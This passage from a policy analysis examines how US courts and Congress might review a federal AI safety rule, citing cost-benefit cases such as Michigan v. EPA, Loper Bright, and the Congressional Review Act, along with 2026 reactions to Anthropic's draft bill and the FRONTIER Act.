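The statute at issue in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) allowed EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". EPA decided that cost was irrelevant to that finding. It estimated that its rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, while cutting toxic emissions would bring only $4 million to $6 million in benefits that it could value in dollars. Counting the fine particles that the same equipment would remove raised the benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that EPA had to consider cost before deciding to regulate. The majority left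 the method largely to the agency and did not require a formal analysis that valued every effect in dollars. OIRA now cites the case for a general rule that agencies must consider cost.

Congress can also bar an agency from considering cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court held that EPA may not consider it when setting national air quality standards, which the Clean Air Act bases on public health. The wording of an AI statute could therefore determine how closely a judge reviews the analysis. A duty to require "appropriate" safeguards would make the agency consider cost, while a standard like the NRC's adequate protection would bar it from doing so for part of the rule. Because the FRONTIER Act would have verifiers weigh a model's benefits against its risks, a developer could argue that Commerce must do the same when it writes the rules.

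*Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) shows how closely a court can examine an agency's economic analysis once cost is relevant. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had required companies to include some shareholders' board candidates in the voting materials they send out. By statute, the SEC had to consider the rule's effect on efficiency, competition and capital formation. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule, finding among other faults that the SEC had assumed frequent use of the rule when estimating its benefits and infrequent use when estimating its costs.

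An agency could easily make the same mistake with a power to block AI models. If it assumed it would use the power often when describing the disasters avoided, but rarely when estimating the cost of delays, a developer could point out the inconsistency. The agency would have to use one forecast of how often it would block a model, even if it declined to forecast catastrophes.

An agency that relies on a cost-benefit analysis can also expose it to judicial review. In *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit said that a serious flaw in an analysis the agency relied on can make the rule unreasonable, though it upheld the rule in that case. Unfortunately, this means an agency that publishes fewer numbers has fewer to defend. When TSA won in 2017, the judges did not mention its break-even figures.

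The clearest example of a court rejecting a rule for a poor comparison of options is *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). EPA had banned most uses of asbestos under a law that then required it to choose the least burdensome adequate measure. The agency had estimated the costs and benefits of the ban and of doing nothing, but not of the options in between. The Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban. An agency that compared a power to block AI models only with doing nothing would invite the same objection. Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, so a judge would be less likely to demand the full comparison unless an AI statute had similar wording.

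### Who decides what the statute means?

Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide the meaning for themselves. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term or to do what is "reasonable". Judges also still defer to agencies on facts and policy.

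After *Loper Bright*, a developer would have a better chance of challenging Commerce's legal authority than its calculations. A judge might decide without deferring to Commerce whether a modified version of an old model counts as "new", unless Congress had clearly left that question to the agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 reporting proposal would have been vulnerable to such a challenge because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that does not mention AI.

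A later administration could use the ruling too. In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to repeal rules that conflict with any of ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Michigan*, and to skip public comment where a rule is clearly unlawful. Agencies must still take comments on repeals that require a factual record, according to the law firm Hobbs Straus's (2025) summary of M-25-36.

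### Secret evidence and deference

Judges in the security cases required the agencies to follow procedure and explain their decisions, but let them choose the level of protection. The D.C. Circuit made TSA take public comment in 2011, then accepted its choice of scanners in 2017. The Ninth Circuit made the NRC discuss terrorism in 2006, then accepted its list of threats in 2009. None of these rulings required either agency to estimate how likely an attack was.

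Classified evidence has mostly helped the government. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision to revoke two foreign pilots' licenses after reading intelligence reports that the pilots could not see. But courts may not need such evidence. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, relying only on the public record although the government had filed classified material. TSA also won in 2017 with its risk analysis still classified.

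Secrecy would work differently for AI, because the companies most likely to sue would hold much of the relevant evidence. The groups that challenged the scanners had never seen TSA's test results. A developer would know its own models better than Commerce would, and could submit detailed evidence that a test was useless or that a week's delay cost far more than the agency had estimated.

A court would probably defer to Commerce on whether testing reduces the risk of catastrophe, as the D.C. Circuit deferred to TSA in 2017. *Business Roundtable* is the best reason to doubt this. The challengers in that case were business groups with evidence about cost, and AI developers would be similar challengers. A judge who saw the dispute as business regulation might not begin with the deference courts give agencies on national security.

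### What Congress can do afterwards

Congress can influence a rule long after passing the law behind it. The chemical plant program ended in 2023 because its authority expired, and two acts of Congress helped delay most of the port card readers until 2029. Advocacy groups can also sue when an agency misses a deadline, as happened with the food rule. OMB treats a date set in a settlement of such a suit like one set by Congress, so a lawsuit could let an AI rule proceed for a time without meeting the ten-for-one order.

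Congress can pass a resolution to cancel a new rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Simple majorities in both chambers are enough, and senators cannot filibuster. The president can veto the resolution, so Congress has mostly succeeded soon after the White House changed parties. After Congress cancels a rule, the agency may not issue a "substantially the same" rule without a new law.

A favorable analysis does little to protect a rule from Congress. In 2000 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a rule against workplace strain injuries, which it estimated would cost $4.5 billion a year and bring $9.1 billion in benefits. Congress canceled the rule in March 2001, two months after President Bush took office. OMB now generally counts a rule that Congress cancels toward the repeals an agency must make, so a new administration has another reason to want rules canceled.

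Congress is more likely to treat an AI rule the way it treated the rule on port card readers. Members could leave the law in place, ask for another study and postpone the hardest duties, which would let them claim credit for acting while sparing companies the cost. Timing could change this. If Commerce finished its rule late in 2028, the Congress that meets in January 2029 could cancel it under a new president, even though an earlier Congress had ordered it. In 2017 Congress canceled an SEC rule on oil and mining companies' payments to governments. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had required that rule, and the SEC had to write a different one.

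### What developers and critics have already said

Most industries in the earlier cases at first resisted regulation, but the largest AI developers are asking for it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei published his plan for pacing AI development on November 30, 2026, and that other companies issued similar calls within hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

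The response in Washington has been cooler. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals. That is true of the White House, but rival companies have made similar proposals. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that officials are losing patience with AI leaders and see them as a political liability. Some critics who want regulation also distrust the companies proposing it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, attacks Trump for saying that no rules are necessary but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

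Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that testing and audits are fixed costs, which large companies can afford and startups can't. If testing cost every covered company $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.2 percent of revenue from a company earning $10 billion and 40 percent from one earning $50 million.

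How strong the objection is therefore depends on who must comply. It is fairly weak against the FRONTIER Act's audits, which would apply only to large developers. It is stronger against Anthropic's draft bill, which treats a model as frontier above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Sacks said in October that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed threshold catches smaller companies over time because computing gets cheaper. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

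Safety advocates think Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on October 16, is too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes their objections. Outside evaluators would need no license, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The requirement to prove an imminent catastrophe would matter most to an economist, because the government would use the power so rarely that it would cost little and prevent little. A low cost in the analysis would therefore not show that the benefits justified it.

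The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar weakness in the federal blueprint it reviewed. A Commerce Department center would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on the center's staffing. The institute suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, government evaluations might be faster and more independent than those run by a new industry of private assessors.

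Amodei wrote in June that AI laws drafted in 2023 and 2024 ran a high risk of being ineffective because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. A developer could make the same argument against any test that Commerce required before researchers had shown that it worked.

The chemical industry's behavior suggests that AI developers would support a law and then fight over its details, probably in their comments on Commerce's cost estimates and definitions. Chemical companies wanted Congress to renew the plant security program, yet their industry petitioned the Coast Guard to exempt many of its sites from card readers. But AI developers' support may be more sincere than the chemical companies' was. Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, and Amodei argues that only a law can bind every competitor. If the largest developers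 supported a strict rule to the end, the main opposition would come from smaller companies and their investors, much as the owners of small planes led the opposition to TSA's private aircraft proposal.
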